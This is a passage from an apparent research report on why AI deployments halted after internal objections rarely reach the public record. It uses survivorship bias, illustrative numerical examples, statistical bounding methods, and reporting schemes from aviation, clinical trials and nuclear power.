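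At least three things could explain why OpenAI found so little misuse of GPT-2. The model may have been less useful to criminals than OpenAI had feared, the delay may have given others time to prepare, or the misuse may have happened where OpenAI couldn't see it. Solaiman and colleagues accepted the last possibility and wrote that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

OpenAI published these findings together with the full model, so they cover months when the public had only the smaller versions. The 774-million-parameter version had been out for about three months, and in Cornell's later tests the full model was only slightly more convincing. Those three months are therefore informative, but three months is a short time to build a propaganda operation. A proper test of the original fear would have to continue well after November 2019.

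Outsiders could also reproduce GPT-2. One group of students published a similar model, partly to show that this was possible, which suggests that withholding GPT-2 achieved less as time went on. Another student, Connor Leahy, planned to publish his own copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. His decision suggests that a public argument for caution can persuade people outside the company.

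A product and the circumstances around it can change a lot before a later release, as Meta's use of face recognition shows. Facebook, which Meta owns, stopped using the technology to suggest tags in photos in 2021, and technical and ethical concerns reportedly kept it out of Meta's first smart glasses that year. By May 2025 Meta was planning to add it to the glasses under the name "Name Tag", according to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026). This version would recognise a user's contacts, or perhaps people with public accounts, but not everyone on the street. Asked about the plan, Meta pointed out that similar products were already on the market.

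Biometric Update's *Meta smart glasses patent reignites facial recognition debate* reports that WIRED found dormant code for the feature in Meta's app in June 2026, and that Meta removed most of it a day later. Meta said in September that it had released nothing to consumers and had made no final decision, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026). If Meta releases the feature and nothing goes wrong, this will show little about the unrestricted search that Facebook held back more than a decade earlier. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra shows little about GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had planned to correct the older model's faults in later versions.

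### What a limited trial can show

A company can test the actual product in a trial before deciding whether to deploy it. The hospital-software company could run its triage tool silently for three months, rating every patient without showing anyone the ratings. Nurses would treat patients as usual, and the company would later compare the ratings with the diagnoses. This largely solves the selective labels problem, because every patient gets a diagnosis whatever the tool recommended. A silent trial can't show whether tired nurses would trust a wrong rating.

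Small trials often miss rare harms. If a trial of 300 patients finds no dangerous errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Among 100,000 patients, a 1% error rate would mean 1,000 dangerous errors. The nurse's objection was about women with chest pain. If only 15 of the 300 patients were in that group, their error rate could be as high as about 18% even though the trial found no errors. A trial therefore needs to include enough of the patients the objection was about.

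The choice of testers can also hide a problem. Meta planned to offer Name Tag first to attendees of a conference for the blind, but did not. Glasses that identify the people in a room would clearly help blind users, few of whom would use them to stalk strangers. The people most at risk, those a wearer might identify, would not have been testing the product.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends letting a neutral third party choose who gets early access. Testers could then try a wider range of uses, and they would have less reason to worry about losing access over an unflattering result. Even so, a staged release may not uncover every possible use. OpenAI's four partners studied bias, detection and misuse because OpenAI was already worried about those subjects, so they could easily have missed a danger that nobody had thought of.

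### Why an unfounded fear can last

If a company releases a product that it wrongly believes is safe, users will probably discover the mistake. Nobody uses a product that was stopped, so users can't correct a mistaken belief that it was dangerous. Over time, the company therefore corrects its overconfident beliefs but keeps its overcautious ones.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that after sitting on a hot stove lid, a cat will never sit on a cold one either. They show that people and organisations can come to avoid risky and new options just by repeating what has worked, even if they don't particularly dislike risk.

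Suppose 100 hospitals try the same fairly good tool for a month. By chance, 20 have an unusually bad month and 20 an unusually good one. The 20 with a bad month drop the tool and go on thinking it is poor. The 20 with a good month keep using it and gradually learn that it is only fairly good. A year later 20 hospitals underrate the tool and none overrates it, although the first month's luck was evenly balanced.

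Narrowing a release reduces this problem but does not remove it. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the argument to people who choose a disliked option less often instead of avoiding it. They still learn less about the options they underrate. A company that gives a feared model to ten customers will learn more than one that cancels it, but more slowly than one that sells it to everybody.

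A stop can also make a company lose what it had already learned. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models an organisation that must accept or reject a series of opportunities. The organisation's information becomes more precise with each consecutive acceptance, but a rejection returns that precision to its initial level. A company that disbands a product team after a stop may lose knowledge in a similar way, since the next team has to work out the risks again.

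The hot stove effect normally begins with a bad experience, whereas an averted deployment may begin with a prediction or a laboratory test. In both cases, the company stops before it gets the experience that could correct its judgment. It can still learn by watching rivals, as Facebook could watch Clearview, but it may conclude from a careless rival's results that the whole technology is hopeless.

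This is not a reason for companies to release more products to see what happens. Denrell and March point out that the remedies also have a drawback, because an organisation that is slower to give up on options that look bad wastes more time on those that really are bad. Learning by release makes sense for a spelling checker, whose mistakes are minor and easy to undo, but much less for a model that might help people attack hospitals or one whose weights nobody can recall.

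### The cost of a wrong stop

The most direct harm from stopping a deployment is that people go without something useful. By late 2019, people were using GPT-2's smaller versions to complete computer code, correct grammar, write poetry and run text games. Withholding the full model for nine months harmed these users only slightly, since the versions they had were improving anyway. A long delay to a triage tool that spots heart attacks better than a busy nurse would do far more harm, because some patients would die waiting without ever knowing that the tool existed.

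A cautious company can also leave the field to a less careful one. On this argument, Google could have tested its face search tool, limited who used it and set a standard for others. But a face search from Google might have made the practice seem normal and spread it to far more people. The two sides disagree about whether Google's version would have replaced Clearview's or added to it, and no one can settle that from Clearview's record alone. Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 raises the same doubt, because OpenAI started the AI race by releasing ChatGPT a few months later.

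These losses help determine how sure a company should be before it stops a release. Suppose that releasing the triage tool would cause 50 deaths if the nurse is right and save 10 lives if she is wrong. If there is a 10% chance that she is right, the expected loss from releasing is 0.1 × 50 = 5 lives and the expected gain is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the company should release it. At 30%, the expected loss is 15 and the expected gain is 7, so the company should hold it back. The expected loss and gain are equal when the chance that she is right is one in six.

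At 30%, holding the tool back is the right decision even though the nurse is probably wrong. If the company faced many such warnings and acted on all of them, about 70% would be false alarms, but it would still have decided correctly each time. A researcher who finds that most of a company's stops were unnecessary therefore cannot conclude from this that the company was too cautious.

Many people argue that a decision should be judged by what was known when it was made. OpenAI could not have known in February 2019 how few people would try to misuse GPT-2, so the lack of much misuse over the next nine months does not show that it was wrong to wait. By the same standard, a company that released a system while ignoring a 30% chance that it would kill 50 people acted badly even if everyone survived.

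This is a fair standard for judging the people involved, but it doesn't show whether the stop prevented harm. Companies could abuse it, since almost any stop looks reasonable if judged only by how worried people were. "What was known" should therefore include what the company could easily have found out. If a two-week silent trial would have answered the nurse's question and nobody ran one, holding the tool back for a year was a poor decision, even if her warning was sensible.

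Outcomes over many decisions also show whether an organisation's estimates are accurate. If the nurse writes down in February that she sees a 30% chance of dangerous errors in women with chest pain, a later trial can show whether those errors occur. One result would be weak evidence of her judgement, since a 30% risk usually doesn't come true. After twenty such forecasts, the company would have some idea whether the errors she gives a 30% chance occur about 30% of the time.

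## How the missing cases distort lessons about safety culture

Accident investigations often find that somebody had warned of the danger and that managers went ahead anyway. These cases can't establish whether companies usually ignore warnings, because when a company acts on a warning in time, there is seldom an accident to investigate. Reading several of them can therefore give the impression that companies usually ignore warnings, whether or not they do.

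### Aircraft, fast-growing economies and persistent founders

The best-known story about survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. American officers supposedly wanted to armour bombers where the returning ones had the most bullet holes, until the mathematician Abraham Wald told them to armour the engines, because planes hit there had not come back. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little evidence for the dramatic parts, and Wald's surviving memoranda do not advise the military on armour. But Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis later confirmed the main idea, writing that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, whereas Wald assumed that hits were spread evenly. A part with few holes was therefore probably one where a hit brought the plane down.

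*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of memoranda from around 1943, works through an example with 400 planes. Of these, 320 returned without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. The other 20 did not return. Wald assumed that enemy fire had downed all 20 and that every hit was equally likely to bring a plane down.

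Let q be the chance of surviving one hit. If 5% of the planes returned with two hits, then 0.05/q² is the share that would have taken two hits if bullets did no damage. Since 80% of the planes took no hits, the shares for one to five hits must add up to 20%:

0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of downing a plane. Wald could then estimate that about 12 of the missing planes went down on their first hit and about 5 on their second.

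Wald could do this because he knew how many planes had taken off. Researchers seldom know how many AI releases a company planned. Their sample is also the opposite of his, since he saw the planes that returned and an incident database mostly contains releases that went wrong. Both samples involve selection on the outcome, which means that cases enter the sample because of how they turned out.

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) tested how studying mainly successful cases had affected a theory in political science. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid economic growth had often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept tight control over workers and unions, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression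 and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and the countries with more of it grew slightly more slowly. She did not claim to have disproved the theory, because other differences between the countries could hide a real effect.

Geddes also found that researchers can make this mistake without looking at the outcome. Among East Asian countries alone, repression seemed to account for 56% of the variation in growth. But East Asian economies grew 5.2% a year on average, compared with 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region largely meant choosing fast growth. A researcher who studies AI companies that have been sued has a similar problem, because lawsuits usually follow harm.

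Jerker Denrell, who also wrote about the hot stove effect, made the same argument about business advice. Krakovsky (2004) reports his example that all successful executives brush their teeth, though nobody thinks this is why they succeeded. Denrell had the idea at a seminar where the speaker praised entrepreneurs for persisting after failures and winning support for projects that others doubted. He thought that failing spectacularly would also require these qualities. Bold strategies tend to produce very good or very bad results, and the companies with very bad results disappear. Anyone who studies only the survivors can therefore conclude that boldness improves results, even if bold companies do no better on average.

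### One thousand planned releases

An invented example shows how the missing cases affect our view of objections to AI systems. Suppose companies plan 1,000 releases, and 200 of them draw a serious internal objection. The companies stop 120 of these because of the objection and release the other 80. Harm follows 20 of those 80 releases and 20 of the 800 that drew no objection.

Suppose also that the public record contains 80% of the harmful releases, 2% of the stops and none of the releases that went well. The figures are illustrative, but stops are recorded much less often than harmful releases for the reasons given earlier in this report.

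| What happened | Number of releases | Number in the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Objection heeded, no release as planned | 120 | 2.4 |
| Objection overruled, harm followed | 20 | 16 |
| Objection overruled, no harm | 60 | 0 |
| No objection, harm followed | 20 | 16 |
| No objection, no harm | 780 | 0 |

A researcher who counts objections in this record finds 16 that companies overruled and, on average, 2.4 that they heeded. Companies therefore appear to heed 13% of serious objections, when they actually heed 60%.

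Evidence of how useful the objections were is also missing from the record. Harm followed 25% of the releases where managers overruled an objection (20 of 80) and 2.5% of those without an objection (20 of 800). Nobody could work out this tenfold difference from the accidents alone, because only half of them followed an objection.

A second invented industry also has 1,000 planned releases, but 560 of them draw objections. Companies stop 120 of those and go ahead with the other 440. The remaining 440 releases draw no objection. Harm follows 20 releases in each group of 440. The public record is the same as the first industry's, with 16 overruled objections, 16 accidents without an objection and 2.4 stops. But in this industry harm is equally likely with or without an objection (4.5%), and companies heed only 21% of objections.

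In the first industry, releases that managers approved over objections were ten times as dangerous as releases nobody objected to, even though the managers could truthfully say that nothing bad had happened in three cases out of four. The objections may have been even better warnings than this comparison suggests, because managers probably stopped the releases that worried them most. Nobody knows what the 120 stopped releases would have done, for the reasons given in the discussion of whether a stop prevented harm.

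### Warnings before every accident

After a disaster, people often say that there were warnings and nobody listened. But even if investigators found a warning before every accident, that would not show that warnings predict accidents. Staff who warn about everything will also have warned before every release that went well.

In a large organisation, investigators can easily find objections before most accidents even if the reviewers couldn't tell which releases were dangerous. Suppose five reviewers look at each planned release, and each objects to 40% of them at random. The chance that none of the five objects is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. An investigator would then find at least one objection before about 92% of accidents.

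An accident that followed an ignored warning would not show that companies usually ignore warnings. A company could receive 100 warnings, act on 99 and have an accident after overruling the last one. Investigators would find one relevant warning, and newspapers could accurately report that management had ignored it. The other 99 would not come up unless somebody asked for them.

Investigators also look much harder for warnings after an accident. They may have lawyers, the power to demand documents, and months to read old emails. Nobody reads the emails about a harmless release with the same care, so warnings in them are easier to miss. Lawsuits add to the imbalance because they expose overruled objections far more often than heeded ones.

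Reporters may also prefer accidents that followed an ignored objection, because these make better stories. If the public record in the first industry held 90% of such accidents but only 50% of the others, it would contain 18 with an objection and 10 without. An objection would then seem to precede 64% of accidents instead of the true 50%.

People also describe a decision differently once they know its outcome. According to Krakovsky, Denrell noticed that we tend to call the same behaviour visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't. If an engineer wrote "I'm not sure about this" in an email, readers could treat it as a serious warning after an accident and as ordinary grumbling otherwise. Coders can reduce this bias by rating how serious an objection was before they learn what happened to the product. Someone would first have to remove the outcome from the documents, which is laborious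 but possible for a few dozen cases.

### When companies choose the cases

Researchers who rely on companies for cases will have the opposite bias. Suppose the companies in the first industry volunteer 12 of their 120 stops for a report on responsible AI, and disclose one of the 80 objections they overruled. Companies would then appear to heed 92% of objections (12 of 13).

The 2021 Reuters article about ethics committees at Google, Microsoft and IBM relied partly on such a sample, so it is very poor evidence of how often those committees stopped a project.

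A sample of cases that companies volunteer can also mislead researchers about why objections succeed. A company is more likely to describe a unanimous vote by an official panel than an argument in a corridor that changed a manager's mind. Every successful objection in the sample might then have gone through a panel, even if panels are no more likely than managers to heed an objection. To judge whether panels help, a researcher would also need to know how many objections they had dismissed.

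Researchers should report the volunteered cases and the accidents separately. Combining them does not reliably cancel out their biases, because the result depends on how many stops the companies volunteer. Adding the 12 volunteered stops to the 16 overruled objections known from accidents gives a heeded share of 43%, which is closer to the true 60%. But if the companies had volunteered 60 stops, the same method would give 79%.

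### Why better teams can report more errors

A well-run organisation can also look worse than a badly run one if the evidence depends on what its staff report. Amy Edmondson expected better-led hospital teams to make fewer drug errors, but she found this effect in a study published in 1996. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises the study in detail.

Edmondson studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by checking patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. She also surveyed the staff about their teams, and 159 of 289 people replied.

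The units with better leadership had more detected errors. The correlation between a unit's error rate and its rating of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The pattern remained when Edmondson took into account the severity of patients' illnesses, which might have been greater in the better-led units.

Her explanation was that people in these units were more willing to report errors, and she had some good evidence for it. The coaching ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that investigators knew about only because someone had volunteered them, but only 0.31 with errors that also turned up in the charts, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with eight units. A second researcher, who had not seen the error counts or the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates except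 for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that her manager made her feel "on trial".

Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so the study doesn't show that open units were safer. It does show that a low error count can come from a frightened team, and that the teams most in need of improvement may produce the least information about what is wrong.

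The same applies to recorded stops at AI companies. The table shows four invented companies, each with 100 planned releases. The other three each have twice as many recorded stops as company A, each for a different reason.

| Company | Releases that draw a serious objection | Share of objections heeded | Share of stops recorded | Recorded stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: starting point | 20 | 50% | 30% | 3 |
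| B: better safety culture | 25 | 80% | 30% | 6 |
| C: more dangerous projects | 40 | 50% | 30% | 6 |
| D: better record-keeping | 20 | 50% | 60% | 6 |

If a good safety culture means that people speak up and managers listen, only company B has a better one than company A. A ranking by recorded stops would give B, C and D the same score. Someone who treated stops as a sign of trouble would rank company A as the worst.

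Edmondson's comparison of two ways of finding errors suggests a way to tell these companies apart. A researcher could separate stops that staff volunteered in interviews from stops that appear in a routine source, such as a complete log of launch dates. If a company has more stops than others in the interviews but not in the log, its staff are probably more willing to talk. If it has more in both, the researcher would need to compare products with similar risks, since a company that makes voice-copying tools probably has more to stop than one that makes spelling checkers.

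Studying teams instead of whole companies also helps. Edmondson's eight units belonged to only two hospitals, yet the highest detected error rate was ten times the lowest. In a company with thousands of engineers, people could easily feel free to object on one team and be afraid to on another.

### Putting bounds on the missing cases

Researchers who can't find the missing cases can still calculate how much difference those cases could make. Suppose the public record contains 2 heeded objections and 16 overruled ones, and the researchers think it captures 1% to 10% of heeded objections and 10% to 40% of overruled ones.

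The second range is lower than the 80% of harmful releases held in the example's record because many overruled objections don't lead to harm. In the first industry, only a quarter of the 80 overruled objections did, so the record holds 16 of the 80, or 20%. The other 64 are almost as hard to find as the stops.

Dividing each count by its capture rate gives an estimate of the true number.

| Capture rate, heeded | Capture rate, overruled | Estimated heeded | Estimated overruled | Heeded share |
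|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20 | 160 | 11% |
| 2% | 20% | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| 1% | 40% | 200 | 40 | 83% |

The same record could therefore come from companies that heed one objection in nine or from companies that heed five in six. The middle row uses the true capture rates, and its result is slightly below 60% because the record contains 2 stops instead of 2.4.

Only the ratio between the two capture rates affects the heeded share. The odds that an objection was heeded are 2/16 times the ratio of the capture rate for overruled objections to the rate for heeded ones. If overruled objections are eight times as likely to become public, the odds are even. Above that ratio, companies heed most objections. Researchers may be able to judge whether the ratio is nearer 3 or 30 without knowing either rate.

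Chance widens the range further. The record contains 2 stops, but any expected number from about 0.24 to 7.2 could plausibly have produced that count, using a standard 95% interval. If 0.24 and 7.2 replace the 2 and the count of overruled objections stays the same, the heeded share ranges from about 1.5% to 95%, instead of 11% to 83%.

Researchers who know the total number of objections can calculate a range for the share a company heeded, without needing capture rates. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, a theoretical paper by Srivastava and Sah (2026), recommends using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski to measure how much selection could distort findings from incident databases. Suppose a company reveals that its staff raised 200 serious objections, and researchers know that it heeded 2 and overruled 16. If it overruled all the others, it heeded 2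 of 200, or 1%. If it heeded all the others, the figure is 184 of 200, or 92%. The gap of 91 percentage points equals the share of objections whose outcome is unknown. Learning the outcome of another 100 would narrow the gap to 41 points, whatever those outcomes were.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend publishing no estimate when the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest. This rule suits counts better than percentages. It would allow an estimate that companies heed between 11% and 83% of objections, even though that range is too wide to show whether they heed most of them.

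Trends can be easier to estimate than totals. If records capture 2% of stops every year, the counts are far too low, but they rise and fall with the true number. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends for this reason. This works only if the capture rate stays roughly constant, and for AI it probably won't. A new law or a famous lawsuit could double the number of recorded stops in a year when companies stopped no more releases than before.

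The number of cases that an entry represents can also change. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some described large numbers of users. A database of stops would have the same difficulty recording an executive's statement that his company "cancelled several projects".

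### Comparing accidents with similar releases

Bounds show how uncertain the share of objections that were heeded is, but researchers may be more interested in whether objections predict harm. Testing this requires data on releases that went well, though a well-chosen sample of them is enough.

Epidemiologists do this in case-control studies, where they start with people who have a disease and compare them with similar people who don't. In the first industry, a researcher could compare the 32 accidents in the public record with a sample of 100 harmless releases. Half of the accidents followed an objection. Of all 840 harmless releases, 60 went ahead over an objection, so the sample would contain about 7 of these. Objections were therefore far more common before accidents. In the second industry, 420 of the 840 harmless releases went ahead over an objection, so the figure would be about 50%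 in both groups. The researcher could therefore tell the two industries apart even though their public records are identical.

A study of harmful releases should compare them with harmless releases that could have caused harm. The political scientists James Mahoney and Gary Goertz call this the possibility principle. They proposed it in 2004 for studies that compare events such as revolutions with cases where the event did not happen. Researchers studying why revolutions occur learn little from a country where one was never possible.

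Ignoring this rule can make objections look more informative than they are. Suppose 400 of the harmless releases were products like spelling checkers, which nobody objected to and which could hardly hurt anyone. Excluding them raises the share of harmless releases that had an objection from 7% (60 of 840) to 14% (60 of 440). Objections still predict harm, but some of the original difference arose only because people don't object to products like spelling checkers.

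Deciding which products could have caused harm takes judgement. Everyone will agree to leave out a spelling checker, but a company might argue that its companion chatbot could never have hurt a child either. Researchers can ask people who don't know the outcome to rate how much harm each product could do, then match products with similar ratings. They should also match on company size, year and number of users, since a chatbot with 100 million users has many more chances to hurt someone than one with 1,000.

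A different pairing, of an overruled objection with a heeded one about a similar product, can help explain why some objections succeed. Theda Skocpol's book on revolutions, as Geddes describes it, makes this kind of comparison between France, Russia and China, which had revolutions, and Prussia and Japan, which did not, despite facing military threats at least as severe as France's. The upper classes in Prussia and Japan lacked the independent wealth and power to block reforms, so the elite did not split. In the AI case, if both objectors had test results but only one had a senior manager's support, that support becomes a plausible explanation for the different outcomes. A researcher would need several more pairs to rule out coincidence.

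Good pairs are hard to find. Gisselquist, a political scientist, reports a common complaint that the guidelines for choosing cases are impossibly difficult to follow. She adds that scholars often admit to choosing cases for practical reasons and pairing them afterwards. Researchers studying averted deployments will be strongly tempted to do the same because so few are public. A researcher with only one case of a heeded objection can make it seem to match almost any other case by choosing which similarities to mention.

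Access is the larger obstacle, because companies usually keep internal messages about harmless releases private. If a researcher reads 10,000 emails about each accident and one press release about each harmless product, the accidents will seem to have had more warnings even if they didn't. The researcher has to search the same kinds of documents equally thoroughly for both groups, which generally requires a company's cooperation.

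### Estimating a total from two lists

The two-list method epidemiologists use is called capture-recapture because biologists developed it to count animals they could catch, mark and release. It estimates the total number of cases by multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the number of cases on both.

Suppose reporters have found 24 of the 120 stops in the first industry and a researcher has found 30 through interviews. If the searches were independent, we would expect about 6 stops to be on both lists, and the estimated total would be 24 × 30 / 6 = 120, which matches the true number.

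Leaked cases are unlikely to meet the method's assumptions. Most obviously, one list influences the other. Once a newspaper has reported a cancelled model, researchers know whom to interview and former employees feel freer to talk. If this raises the overlap from 6 to 15 while the lists stay the same length, the estimate falls to 48. The overlap can also be too small, and the estimate too high, if for instance people who have spoken to a reporter refuse to take further risks.

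The method also assumes that, on at least one of the lists, every case had the same chance of appearing. Suppose 20 of the 120 stops happened at famous companies. Reporters find 12 of these and 12 of the other 100, while the researcher finds 15 in each group, so the lists still have 24 and 30 cases. Even if neither search influenced the other, the expected overlap is now 9 at the famous companies and 1.8 elsewhere, or 10.8 in total. The estimate is 24 × 30 / 10.8, or about 67, which misses nearly half of the stops.

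Estimating the two groups separately solves this in theory. The estimate is 12 × 15 / 9 = 20 for the famous companies and 12 × 15 / 1.8 = 100 for the others. But in a real study the overlap must be a whole number of stops. For the other companies, an overlap of one would give an estimate of 180, an overlap of three would give 60, and with no overlap the formula would divide by zero.

Anonymous accounts also make it harder to recognise when both lists contain the same case. If the accounts of three of the six shared stops are too vague to match, the researcher finds an overlap of only three and the estimate doubles to 240. Matching vague accounts too readily would make the estimate too low.

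The two searches also need to cover the same period, which is difficult when a case can take years to surface. Capture-recapture estimates only the cases that one of the searches could have found, and some stops may have no chance of appearing on either list. If only the nurse and the manager know why the hospital triage tool was late, and neither will talk, neither search can find their case. For leaked stops, researchers should treat the result as a rough figure and say whether each known problem would raise or lower it.

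### What accident studies establish well

Despite these problems, accident studies are often the best source on how a warning was overruled, because investigators can trace it from the person who raised it to the person who made the decision. They may find that a manager read the warning and disagreed, or that someone removed it from a presentation before the manager saw it. These failures need different remedies, and a researcher can tell them apart without knowing how common either is.

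Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Macrae of the first case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Because it was a transport accident, regulators had published detailed reports on how the system was built and run. Macrae used these and other reports to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones as well as technical faults. He would have learned much less from the news stories that make up most incident databases.

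Engineers can learn from his study what to check in their own systems, but not how much each of the 24 sources raises the chance of a crash, because some may be just as common in companies whose cars have never hit anyone. In *Insights and Pitfalls*, David Collier and James Mahoney argue that selection bias should concern qualitative researchers even if they don't want to generalise. One danger they discuss is "complexification based on extreme cases", in which the unusual factors behind an extreme outcome make the explanation more complicated than it should be.

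A single accident can also disprove a general claim. If a company says its review process makes it impossible to release a product over a safety team's objection, one documented case of such a release refutes the claim. Likewise, an accident with no warning refutes the claim that accidents always come with a warning. In the first industry, 16 of the 32 recorded accidents had no objection, so heeding every objection would not have prevented those 16.

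Accident studies can also suggest which explanations to test elsewhere. Suppose five investigations find that the objector reported to a manager whose bonus depended on the launch. That doesn't show that such bonuses cause companies to overrule objections, since they may be just as common where objections succeed. But it gives researchers a reason to record whether the manager had such a bonus in every case, including the few heeded objections and the harmless releases. They need that comparison to learn whether the bonus made a difference.

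## Which reporting schemes would put stopped deployments on record

The maker of the hospital triage tool might be willing to report that it held the tool back because a nurse objected, but it would have no obvious place to send the report. AI incident databases rely mostly on news stories, and nearly all legal reporting duties begin with a release or with harm. Many proposals for AI borrow from reporting schemes that older industries have run for decades. The test for each scheme is whether it would record both a release that a company cancelled after an internal objection and the reason for cancelling it.

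### Aviation: reports from the people on the spot

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, therefore paid for a shared system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. The FAA asked NASA to run it because NASA has no power to punish pilots.

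NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explain what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else describes an unsafe event or a hazard. The form has a strip for the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They pass on reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, they send an alert without names to an organisation that can fix it.
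3. The analysts group reports about the same event and choose some for detailed study. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA deletes anything that could identify the reporter or other people in the report. It returns the strip as a receipt, keeps no copy and destroys the original report.
5. The reports chosen for detailed study enter a public database.

Reporters also get some protection from punishment. The FAA may still find that they broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if the violation was accidental and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. They must also have had no violation in the previous five years, and have filed the report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the reports, though it can act on what it learns from other sources.

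ASRS received 11,992 reports in June 2026, almost half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). It averaged about 400 a month in its early days. But ASRS warns against using its reports to estimate the total frequency of a problem or a stable trend, as noted in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a similar catalogue for AI agents.

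A cancelled product would fit badly into ASRS. A NASA briefing (2017) says the system keeps the month, time of day, location, aircraft model, type of event and type of reporter for every report. These fields describe something that happened to an aircraft, and most reporters are the people who were flying, guiding or repairing it. The protection it offers reporters also appeals mainly to people who may have broken a rule. A manager who cancels a dangerous product hasn't broken a rule and so gains nothing by reporting the cancellation.

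ASRS covers some stops. Its researchers have studied rejected take-offs, in which a crew abandons a take-off on the runway. A mechanic could also report a hazardous part before anyone flew with it, and might mention that the airline had delayed the aircraft. But the report would include the reason for the delay only if the mechanic knew it and wrote it down. NASA would then delete the details a researcher needs to check that reason.

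### Clinical trials: registering the plan first

Medical researchers describe a trial in a public registry before they know how it will end. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered before the first patient enrolled. On ClinicalTrials.gov, a sponsor that stops a trial must update the trial's status and explain why. "Suspended" means the trial may resume, and "terminated" means it will not. "Withdrawn" means the sponsor stopped the trial before anyone enrolled, so a withdrawn trial corresponds to an averted deployment rather than to an AI system withdrawn after deployment.

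The registry also changes an entry's status to "unknown" if the planned completion date has passed and the sponsor hasn't confirmed the entry for two years. A similar register for AI would show, for example, that a triage tool was due in March and did not appear, even if nobody at the company would discuss it.

If a trial is registered, the registry also shows whether it was stopped. The stated reason is less reliable because sponsors word it themselves, as with the failed drug projects. American law requires registration only within 21 days after the first patient enrols, so a sponsor that doesn't need to publish in a journal can drop a plan before then without registering it.

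Clinical trial sponsors often fail to report results as the law requires. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under American law. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of them on time and for 64% by the time of the study. The figures cover results rather than reasons for stopping, but they show that a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a complete record.

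Even patchy compliance would improve the record on AI. Only 6 of the 1,000 averted deployments in the invented funnel reached a database. If companies registered every planned release and eventually reported the outcome of 64%, the register would show the outcomes of 640 of these deployments. If the people involved recognised the objection as the cause in half of those cases, it could be recorded in up to 320 entries.

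### Nuclear power: a duty to report before harm

American nuclear plants must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a licensee event report within 60 days of discovering certain problems, even if nobody was hurt. These include serious damage to a safety barrier, a fault that could have kept a safety system from working, and a shutdown required by the operating limits in the plant's licence. The report covers the cause, the possible consequences and the plant's response, and the NRC makes it public.

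The NRC uses these reports to estimate how likely a problem was to lead to reactor core damage. It calls the problem a precursor if the chance was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. No accident followed, but the NRC classed the hole as a significant precursor.

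The rule on required shutdowns comes closest to passing the test. It records stops required by a written limit, which are much like cancelling a model because it failed a preset evaluation. But if a manager delays restarting a reactor because an engineer is uneasy about a valve, the plant has to file a report only if the valve meets one of the criteria, and the report would cover the valve, not the conversation between the engineer and the manager. The scheme also depends on the NRC knowing about every plant because it licenses them all, whereas no regulator has a list of planned AI releases.

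Other industries also collect information before harm occurs. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and that the Basel II banking rules use near misses to assess risk.

### Whether people learn from near misses

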